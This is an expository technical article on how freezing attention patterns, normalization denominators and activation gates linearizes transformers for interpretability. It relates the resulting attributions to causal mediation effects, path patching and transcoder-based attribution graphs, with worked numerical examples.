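# Freezing Nonlinear Components in Interpretability, and What It Does to Causal Claims

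## How freezing a component makes a network linear

Freezing is a technique in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A researcher runs the network on one input, records some of the quantities it computes, and then treats them as constants. With the right choice of quantities, the remaining computation is linear. The output is then a sum of contributions, each from one part of the network or one piece of the input. Several widely used tools for explaining language models depend on this step, including methods that score the importance of individual neurons and methods that draw the computation behind a single answer as a graph.

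The network computes the frozen quantities from its input, so they would differ on another input. An explanation that holds them fixed can therefore account for an output exactly without showing what the network would have done if something had been changed.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits,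 one score for each possible next token. Since every component writes by addition, the logits are a sum of separate contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum term by term. Each contribution depends, often nonlinearly, on what the component read from the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position q, a head outputs a weighted sum over positions k:

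output at q = Σ_k A_qk v_k

The weights A_qk are the attention pattern. The head's QK circuit produces them by scoring each position against position q and applying a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The OV circuit produces the vectors v_k, each a linear function of the residual stream at k, and so determines what the head copies once the weights are given. This separation can cause visible errors. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit copies from "keep" in the same way whether the current word is "in" or "at".

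The other main component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The activation function's outputs are called neurons. The simplest activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. SiLU (also called Swish) and GELU are smooth functions with a similar shape. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which makes two linear projections of the same vector, passes one through an activation function, and multiplies the two entry by entry.

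The network normalizes the input vector to each of these blocks. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, used in models such as Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

A feature is a direction or unit that a researcher treats as one piece of the computation. Features usually come from a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a vector of activations using a small number of active units. A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and observing the effect on the output. Steering means setting an activation to a chosen value, such as the negative of its original value.

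### The quantities that researchers freeze

Embedding, addition into the residual stream, the OV circuit and the MLP's matrices are all linear. The nonlinear parts are the softmax, the division in the normalization step, and the activation functions with their gates. In each case, the network multiplies or divides a signal by a factor that it computes from its input. Freezing holds this factor at its value for x*, the input on which the researcher ran the network, and lets the signal vary.

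| Component | Live | Frozen at x* | Factor held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Σ_k A_qk(x) v_k | Σ_k A_qk(x*) v_k | attention pattern |
| RMSNorm | x / s(x), with s(x) = √(ε + mean of x²) | x / s(x*) | denominator |
| SiLU | x · σ(x) | x · σ(x*) | sigmoid gate |
| ReLU | x · [1 if x > 0, else 0] | x · [1 if x* > 0, else 0] | on or off state |

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attention, RMSNorm and SiLU rules in exactly this form.

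A frozen component can respond to a changed input very differently from the live one. Doubling a vector before RMSNorm leaves the live output practically unchanged because the denominator doubles too, but if the denominator is frozen, the output doubles. A SiLU unit frozen at x* = 1 keeps its gate at about 0.73, so at x = −1 it outputs about −0.73, while the live unit outputs about −0.27. A ReLU unit frozen in its on state at x* = 2 outputs −1 when x = −1, while the live unit outputs 0.

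In a gated MLP, both of the branches being multiplied depend on the input, so the researcher has to choose how to divide credit between them. If one branch outputs 3 and the other 2, their product is 6. Holding the first branch fixed assigns all 6 to the second. The half rule, which comes from an older family of attribution methods called layer-wise relevance propagation, instead halves the gradient through the product and so assigns 3 to each branch. Without either correction, multiplying the ordinary gradient by the value assigns 6 to each branch, or 12 in total. Both corrections give the right total but divide it differently, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which division is better.

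Methods also differ in what they freeze. Elhage and colleagues froze only attention patterns, in small models without MLPs, and ignored normalization. They thought the GELU in an ordinary MLP ruled out the same treatment. Later researchers applied it to MLPs anyway, by splitting the activation function into a signal and a gate, as in the table. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds patterns, denominators and gates constant to score how much each component matters, and Arora and colleagues do the same for single neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes patterns and denominators but not the gates of the original MLPs, and uses transcoder features to stand in for the MLPs' computation. A more recent application of RelP, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), freezes denominators and activation gates but computes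 the gradient through attention as usual. "The frozen network" therefore means different things in different papers, and a result about one version may not hold for another.

### Why the frozen network is exact on its own input

Golden (2025) states in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that many open-weight language models consist entirely of operations that can be written as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Freezing replaces A(x) with A(x*), the matrix recorded at a particular input x*. When the frozen network runs on that same input, its first operation returns the same output as the live one. The second operation then receives the input at which its own matrix was recorded, so its output also matches, and so on up to the logits. Each frozen operation is linear, so the whole chain is linear too, except that any bias terms add constants.

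Golden checked this numerically on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The frozen linear map, which has one matrix per input token, reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. Applying the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with nothing frozen, to the same input gave a result far from the output. An earlier draft, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), gives errors of around 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error shrinks as precision increases, as expected if rounding were its only source.

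This agreement holds by construction. For any function f and any nonzero input x*, multiplying x* by the ratio f(x*)/x* returns f(x*). Squaring, frozen at 3, becomes "multiply by 3", which correctly gives 9 for an input of 3 but gives 12 for an input of 4, whose square is 16. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* uses this ratio for activation functions, holding f(x)/x constant with a tiny correction to avoid dividing by zero. An exact match on x* is therefore not evidence that the frozen description captures how the network works, since the two would match whatever the network was doing.

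Golden calls the map "pointwise" linear. A ReLU network without biases is piecewise linear, which means its matrix stays the same across a region of inputs until some unit switches on or off. A transformer's frozen matrix has no such region. The right matrix is very different even for nearby inputs, so a researcher must compute it again for every input. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar warning about the per-prompt model behind their graphs, which reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt. They write that this match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, and that one has to perturb both and compare the results to find out.

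### A head with two positions

A head small enough to work by hand shows what freezing leaves out. It reads from two positions. The first carries an adjustable number x, and the head copies it as 2x; the second always supplies the value 1. The attention scores are x·ln 3 for the first position and 0 for the second, so the softmax gives the first position a weight of A = 3ˣ / (3ˣ + 1). The output is

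y = A · 2x + (1 − A) · 1

At x = 1 the weight is 0.75 and the output is 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 1 = 1.75. Freezing the attention pattern there gives

y = 1.5x + 0.25

which splits the output into 1.5 from the first position and 0.25 from the second. At other values of x the two versions separate.

| x | Live weight A | Live output | Frozen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (where frozen) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
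| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 3.70 | 3.25 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |

The input x supplies the content that this head copies and also helps set how strongly the head attends to that content. The frozen version keeps only the first effect. When x falls from 1 to 0, the live head shifts weight toward the second position, whose constant value of 1 offsets part of the drop, so the output falls by 1.25 rather than the 1.5 that the frozen version predicts. When x rises to 2, the shift in attention adds to the increase in output, so the frozen version underestimates it. At x = −1, the frozen version gets the sign of the output wrong.

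A little algebra gives the size of the gap:

live output − frozen output = (A − 0.75)(2x − 1)

The gap between the frozen and live outputs is the change in attention multiplied by the difference between the values at the two positions. Freezing the pattern therefore causes little error if attention would barely have changed or if the two values are similar. At x = 0.5, both positions have the value 1, so the frozen and live outputs are equal even though the attention weight has fallen to about 0.63. With more positions, the gap is the sum over k of each weight's change times the vector v_k.

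### Freezing backward and clamping forward

Researchers use "freezing" for two different procedures. One acts on the backward pass, which computes gradients by working from the output back toward the input. The network runs forward as usual, and no activation changes. The researcher marks certain quantities with a stop-gradient (the detach operation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library), and the backward pass treats them as constants. The result is a set of slopes, and multiplying a slope by an activation, or by a change in one, gives a contribution. The method takes little compute. In *circuit-tracer*, software for building graphs of these contributions, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) need one backward pass to get the contributions of all earlier features to a given feature.

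In the two-position head, a stop-gradient on the attention pattern gives a slope of 1.5 at x = 1, while the ordinary gradient is about 1.71. The difference of about 0.21 is the effect of x on the output through attention, which freezing omits even for very small changes in x. The frozen head matches the original head's value at x = 1 but not its slope. Ameisen and colleagues compare their per-prompt model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of frozen attention, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope.

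The other way to freeze a component, clamping, acts on a forward pass. Elhage and colleagues introduce it as a thought experiment in which a researcher runs the model twice, saving the attention patterns from the first run and forcing the model to use them in the second. The researcher can change something in the second run, even by a large amount, and see how it affects the rest of the network while the clamped parts stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues used clamped attention patterns to measure how much a two-layer model relies on one head passing its output through another. Path patching, which tests chosen routes through a network, also depends on clamping.

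If every nonlinear factor is frozen, the two procedures give the same result. In the two-position head, clamping the pattern and lowering x from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 1.5, as the stop-gradient slope predicts. The procedures give different results when a researcher clamps less in the forward run than the stop-gradients covered. To test their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model with its attention patterns clamped, but let the MLPs in later layers respond. This test is harder than repeating the linear calculation but easier than one that lets attention respond too.

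With ReLU, applying a stop-gradient to a unit's on or off state doesn't change the gradient, because the state has zero slope everywhere except at the switching point and is already treated as a constant. Clamping the state in a forward run can change the network's activations substantially, since a unit that would otherwise have switched off stays on and passes negative values to the rest of the network.

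Researchers hold four broad views on freezing. Some defend it because it lets them explain one part of a network at a time, and others because it scores the importance of components more accurately than the plain gradient does. Critics respond that the frozen part often contains the explanation. A fourth group would base causal claims on interventions in the unfrozen network. The groups disagree about whether frozen graphs predict the effects of interventions, what happens when an intervention switches units on or off, and whether a network's compensation for a change should count as part of that change's effect.

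## Direct effects, total effects and path patching

When x drops from 1 to 0 in the two-position head, the frozen version's output falls by 1.5 and the live head's by only 1.25. The 1.5 is a narrower measure, the amount the output would fall if the head kept attending exactly as before. Epidemiologists have studied effects of this kind since at least the early 1990s, under the name causal mediation analysis. Their definitions let us state precisely what a frozen explanation measures.

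### Effects that run through a mediator

A mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and an outcome. In an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so aspirin is the mediator. Let Y(x, z) be the outcome under treatment x with aspirin intake z, and let Z(x) be the intake that treatment x causes. We can measure several effects of moving a patient from x* (no drug) to x (drug).

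| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) |
| Controlled direct effect at z | Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z) |
| Natural direct effect | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) |

For the total effect, an experimenter gives the patient the drug and lets their aspirin use change in response. For the controlled direct effect, the experimenter prescribes the same dose of aspirin with and without the drug. For the natural direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes the same amount of aspirin as before treatment. For the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes the amount of aspirin that the drug would have led them to take.

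*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) points out that each value of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect. These effects can differ completely. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the untreated intake, which is zero. The controlled direct effect at a prescribed dose of aspirin is not zero.

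Natural effects are hard to measure in people, since a researcher would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Neural networks avoid this difficulty because a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) noted when they applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. If two researchers get different direct effects for the same network and the same change of input, they have most likely used different definitions.

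A frozen attention pattern is a mediator held at its observed value. The input on which the researcher recorded the pattern takes the place of x*, and a frozen contribution corresponds to a natural direct effect. Because the frozen network is linear, the contribution of x is exactly the amount by which the output would fall if x were set to zero while the frozen quantities kept their recorded values. Normalization denominators and gates are also mediators, and freezing any of them excludes the effects of x that pass through it. Hanna and colleagues describe an edge in an attribution graph as the direct effect of one feature on another, conditioned on the attention pattern, and a feature's total effect as the change in the model's performance when the feature is set to zero and the consequences spread along every path.

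### The two-position head, taken apart

Lowering x from 1 to 0 cuts the value at the first position from 2 to 0 and the attention weight A on that position from 0.75 to 0.5. Combining each value of x with each value of A gives four outputs.

| | A = 0.75 | A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| x = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The live head produces only 1.75 and 0.50, so the total effect of lowering x is −1.25. The other two outputs require clamping attention. With attention held at its original value of 0.75, lowering x changes the output from 1.75 to 0.25, an effect of −1.5 along the value path. With attention held at its new value of 0.5, lowering x changes the output from 1.50 to 0.50, an effect of −1.0. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* calls the −1.5 effect the pure direct effect, also known as Pearl's natural direct effect, and the −1.0 effect the total direct effect.

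The effect through the attention path also has two values, and its sign depends on what the first position contains. If x stays at 1 and only the weight moves, the output falls by 0.25, because the head shifts weight from the first position, which has value 2, to one with value 1. If x is already 0, the same shift raises the output by 0.25, because the first position now has value 0.

Starting from x = 1, the value path alone gives −1.5 and the attention path alone gives −0.25. Together they make −1.75, which overshoots the total effect by 0.5. The missing +0.5 is the interaction. The general formula in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* is

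Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) + Y(x*, Z(x*))

and for the head this comes to 0.50 − 1.50 − 0.25 + 1.75 = 0.5. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, write that statisticians often regard this term as a nuisance, and argue that it can hold important clinical information. In the head it has a simple meaning. The value at the first position falls by 2, but the head now gives that position a quarter less weight, so 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 of the fall never reaches the output.

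A researcher who wants only two terms has to include the interaction in one or both of them. Adding it to the attention path gives −1.5 + 0.25, and adding it to the value path gives −1.0 − 0.25, both of which equal −1.25. Pearl proves the general result that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they may not in a nonlinear system.

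If attention is clamped at weight a, the direct effect of lowering x from 1 to 0 is −2a, which can be anything from 0 to −2. The direct effect of x therefore has no single value until we specify the attention weight. Freezing attention at its value on the recorded input is one way to choose that weight. But if a head gave a position no weight on that input, the position's frozen contribution is zero even if the head would have attended to it strongly after a small change, as with Pearl's aspirin patient.

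### How far the effects add up in language models

Vig and colleagues measured direct and indirect effects with attention weights as the mediator. They gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of two continuations, one that stereotypically suits the nurse and one that suits the farmer. To get the direct effect, they changed "she" to "he" while holding the attention weights from the pronoun at their original values. To get the indirect effect, they kept "she" and imposed the weights that "he" would have produced.

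When Vig and colleagues did this for all heads at once, the direct and indirect effects added up approximately to the total effect. They found this surprising for such a nonlinear model, and showed that it holds only when the interaction is close to zero. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every size of GPT-2 except the smallest, a distilled version with 82 million parameters. For these prompts, an explanation with frozen attention would therefore have left out more than half of the total effect, even though the interaction was small.

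Single neurons gave a very different result. On sentences like "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues changed the profession to "man" or "woman" and measured the indirect effect through each neuron separately. In GPT-2 small these effects summed to 4.0, whereas changing all the neurons together gave 112.3. Some of this gap probably arises because the measure is based on a ratio of two probabilities, so many small effects can multiply where logits would add. Even so, the gap shows that a sum of separately measured effects can be far from their joint effect.

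### Path patching in the indirect-object study

Holding a mediator fixed blocks every path through it. Pearl also defines path-specific effects. To measure one, a researcher sends the changed value of x along chosen paths and the original value along all the others. Path patching does this inside a neural network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". *The Same But Different* (2024) called path patching the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability.

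The method needs two inputs: the original sentence, and an altered one in which three unrelated names replace the original names. It also needs a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. (Queries and keys determine the attention pattern, and values are the vectors that the head copies.) The procedure has four steps:

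1. Run the network on both sentences and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again. Give the sender the output that it had on the altered sentence, clamp every other attention head to its stored output from the original sentence, and recompute the MLPs and the normalization.
3. Save the values that the receivers would take in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the saved values inserted at the receivers, and let everything after them respond.

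The result is the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The unmodified model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference sharply. These three attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, which is why they are called Name Mover Heads. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so those two normally work against the correct answer.

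Wang and colleagues then made the Name Movers' queries the receivers and found four earlier heads, the S-Inhibition Heads. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers shifted attention toward the first "John", so the S-Inhibition Heads evidently keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name. In a third round, they made the S-Inhibition Heads' values the receivers and found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads. With average activations in place of all the other heads, it reached 87% of the model's logit difference.

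Wang and colleagues also measured an interaction in a real network. The S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. They inverted each signal separately and then both together, this time letting all later heads respond, because some Name Movers depend on others. Inverting the position signal lowered the logit difference by 4.54 when the identity signal was intact and by 4.93 when the identity signal was also inverted. The interaction is therefore about 0.4 out of a total change of 6.7, which is small enough to make it fairly safe to speak of the effect of each signal.

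### Path patching on any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A researcher can then feed the altered input into the copies for the chosen paths and the original input into the rest, which produces exactly the output that Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect requires.

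A small network shows how this works, and how it differs from freezing. The first layer doubles its input and the second squares its input, and each adds its result to the residual stream. With a separate copy of the input for each path, the output is

(2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀

When every copy is 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0 tests the path through both layers and lowers the output to 4, an effect of −8. Setting only x₂ to 0 tests the path that skips the first layer and enters the second, and lowers the output to 7, an effect of −5. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 9, which is less than the 13 obtained by adding the two separate reductions.

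In the same network, the second layer receives 3 and squares it, so freezing replaces the squaring with multiplication by 3. The path through both layers then contributes 6 and the path that skips the first layer contributes 3, which add up to exactly 9. They add up because the multiplier is an additional mediator, which freezing holds at 3. Path patching instead recomputes the square after each change, so the effect of one path depends on what the other path supplies.

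### What stays clamped in each method

Published versions of path patching differ in how they treat MLPs and normalization, and some freeze less than a reader might expect from the name. Wang and colleagues count a path as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it passes through MLPs. The "direct effect" of a Name Mover head on the logits therefore includes its effect through later MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat an MLP as a component like any other, so the researcher decides whether the tested path runs through it. They recompute each normalization step along with the head it precedes.

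In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a simpler form, direct path patching, which changes one component's contribution to the input of one later component and leaves all other components' inputs unchanged. In a gradient-based version, Nanda treats the normalization factor as a constant.

| Method | Other attention heads | MLPs along the way | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching, indirect-object study | whole outputs clamped | recomputed | recomputed |
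| Path patching, general form | recomputed if on the tested path | recomputed if on the tested path | recomputed with the head it precedes |
| Direct path patching, gradient version | unchanged | unchanged | denominator frozen |
| Attribution graph | pattern frozen, values pass through | outputs held fixed, features as separate nodes | denominator frozen |

The difference between the first and last entries in the column for attention heads is easy to overlook. Suppose an earlier head supplies x to the two-position head, and x falls from 1 to 0. If the researcher clamps the two-position head's whole output, it stays at 1.75, so the effect through this route is 0. If the researcher freezes only the attention pattern, the new value still passes through the OV circuit and the effect is −1.5, compared with −1.25 in the live network.

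Ferrando and colleagues show that with frozen attention patterns, a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer becomes a sum over four paths: straight to the output, through the first head, through the second head, and through both in sequence. A change in the first head's output can therefore reach the logits directly or through the second head. Clamping the second head's whole output removes the indirect route, while freezing only its pattern keeps it. The two methods can therefore give different direct effects for the first head even if both measurements are correct.

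The S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend. Clamping the Name Movers' outputs or freezing their attention patterns blocks that route, so neither would have revealed it. Wang and colleagues found it because they chose the Name Movers' queries as receivers and let these heads recompute their attention patterns in the final run.

### What a path-patching result supports

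A large path effect supports a claim about how much the output changes when the chosen path carries information from the altered input and the clamped components keep their values from the original. The claim is specific to that altered input, because a different one can produce a different effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. The model's next token was a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they added noise to the input of head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6), but stayed at 88.0% when they patched in the head's activation for a different number. They suggest that the head helps the model recognize that the preceding token is a number, which remains true when one number replaces another.

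Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use path patching to test whether a proposed set of paths is enough to explain a behavior. They feed the altered input into all the other paths and check how much of the original behavior remains. Their main test was on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In a two-layer attention-only model, the standard account of how these heads work explained only 28.2% of their effect on the model's loss. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%.

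Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that the paths are sufficient. If several identical components determine an output by majority vote, any set containing a majority will pass, even though the remaining components have the same function.

Path patching also doesn't predict what happens when a researcher removes a component. The Name Movers had the largest positive direct effects on the correct answer, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the task, which they couldn't do in the original path-patching runs because step 2 clamps them to their stored outputs.

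Wang and colleagues then repeated the path-patching experiment with the Name Movers knocked out. Heads that had contributed little now had the largest effects. One of the two heads that had worked against the correct answer now favored it, so even the sign of its direct effect depended on the rest of the network.

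## The case for freezing: explain one part of the network at a time

The parts of a network can depend on one another, as the heads in the indirect-object circuit do. Researchers who defend freezing treat this interdependence as a reason to study one part at a time. They split the explanation of a transformer's output into two steps. First, they freeze the attention patterns and explain how the output follows from them. The second step, which they leave for later, is to explain why the heads attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues describe frozen attention this way and call it a standard approach.

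### Why the two steps separate

The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues, who ask whether it is principled to treat a head's QK and OV circuits independently. Their answer rests on the algebra of a one-layer model without MLPs. Let t_k be the token at position k, written as a vector with a single 1 in it, and let W_E and W_U be the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The logits at position q are

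logits at q = W_U W_E t_q + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_qk (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_k

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output, and each head h adds another term. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. The attention scores come from a second matrix of the same shape, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, where each entry is how strongly one token attends to another. Freezing the pattern A lets a researcher study this second matrix separately. In a model this small, a researcher can in principle complete both steps by reading two tables, although with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each table has 2.5 billion entries.

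The second step, explaining the attention, is harder in a model with two layers. The QK circuit of a second-layer head reads what the first-layer heads wrote, so explaining its attention means tracing another set of paths. Elhage and colleagues traced the attention of the induction heads in a two-layer model back to a first-layer head that attends to the previous token.

The same algebra reaches partway into an MLP. If W_I is the MLP's input matrix, the values that enter its activation function are

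W_I W_E t_q + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_qk (W_I W_OV^h W_E) t_k

With attention frozen, the input to each neuron is a sum over tokens, just as the logits are. Elhage and colleagues could go no further because they could rarely tell what a neuron represented. To continue through deeper networks, researchers needed interpretable units inside the MLP and a way to calculate the connections between them.

### Transcoders in place of MLPs

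Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct their input activations using units that are more interpretable than neurons, but they don't show how an MLP computes one feature from another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the gradient connecting the two features changes from input to input. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence without knowing whether it does so in others, or whether English surnames have the same effect.

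A transcoder learns to imitate the whole MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active. For an MLP input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared difference between TC(x) and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty on the size of the activations z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature i has an encoder vector e_i (a row of W_enc), which sets how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector d_i (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to j at the same position is

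z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Apart from the scale by which normalization divides the vector, only z_i depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends. A contribution through an attention head has one more factor that depends on the input, the attention weight A_qk. Position k contributes A_qk × (e_j · W_OV x_k), where x_k is the residual stream at that position.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, replacing an MLP with its transcoder raised the model's prediction error no more than replacing the MLP's output with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. In a blind evaluation of 50 random features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

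Dunefsky and colleagues' more telling test was to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the contributions at its own position came from features for semicolons. Attention heads brought in contributions from earlier positions, where the active features stood for a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside citations, and the text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They did this without explaining why any head had attended to the surname or the year, so the first step alone can yield a correct prediction. They ran nine such studies and acknowledge that more systematic tests would make a stronger case.

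### Going back for the attention pattern

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, carried out both steps with the same set of features. They first attributed an output through the OV circuits and transcoders with attention fixed, then picked the attention weights that mattered and attributed those. An attention score before the softmax is a product of two residual vectors with a fixed matrix between them, so it splits exactly into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position.

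Ge and colleagues used the example sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", GPT-2 small has to predict "M". In the first step, they explained a feature that promotes this prediction. A single feature at the first "M" supplied 35.0% of its activation, and seven related features supplied another 33.0%, mostly through one head in layer 5. In the second step, they asked why that head attended to the first "M". The leading pairs matched a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature at the first "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web". They then repeated the first step on this feature and traced it to a layer-2 head that attends to the previous token.

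The example supports the claim that freezing only postpones the explanation of attention. It also shows how much the first step leaves unexplained, since from that step alone we would have learned only that the model copied an earlier "M". Even the second step explains only the attention score. A large score doesn't by itself explain a large attention weight, because the softmax compares each score with the scores of all other positions.

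Ge and colleagues also prove that the activation of the final node in their graph equals the total attribution of the nodes that have no inputs, even after a researcher removes other nodes. This lets researchers calculate, without ablating anything in the model, what share of an output a smaller circuit accounts for. Ge and colleagues count this as an advantage because ablation can cause backup heads to take over, as in the indirect-object study. However, the share describes the frozen calculation and doesn't predict what the live network would do without the removed parts.

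### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs on the same logic as Dunefsky and colleagues but changed the dictionary. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is the original MLP's output there, the transcoder computes

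a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{m→ℓ} a^m

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The first line gives the feature activations at layer ℓ. The second sums what features at layer ℓ and earlier layers write there, giving an estimate ŷ^ℓ of the MLP's output y^ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error between ŷ^ℓ and y^ℓ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it discourages activating another feature more than increasing an activation that is already large.

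Cross-layer transcoders shorten graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating further Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1 that write to many layers at once. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may misdescribe the network. Ameisen and colleagues note that in the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph omits this.

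The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the smaller model and 235 in Haiku. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the smaller model and 21.7% for Haiku, so the features leave a noticeable part of the MLPs' output unexplained.

### The local replacement model

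Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with its estimate ŷ^ℓ and call the resulting network the replacement model. It computes its own attention patterns instead of using frozen ones from the original model. They tested it on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

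To study one prompt they therefore build a local replacement model, which can't drift away from the original on that prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, a version of the method for image generators, list the three substitutions that define it:

1. Each normalization step keeps the denominator recorded on this input.
2. Each attention layer keeps its value and output matrices but uses the recorded attention pattern.
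3. Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus a constant error term, equal to the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's estimate.

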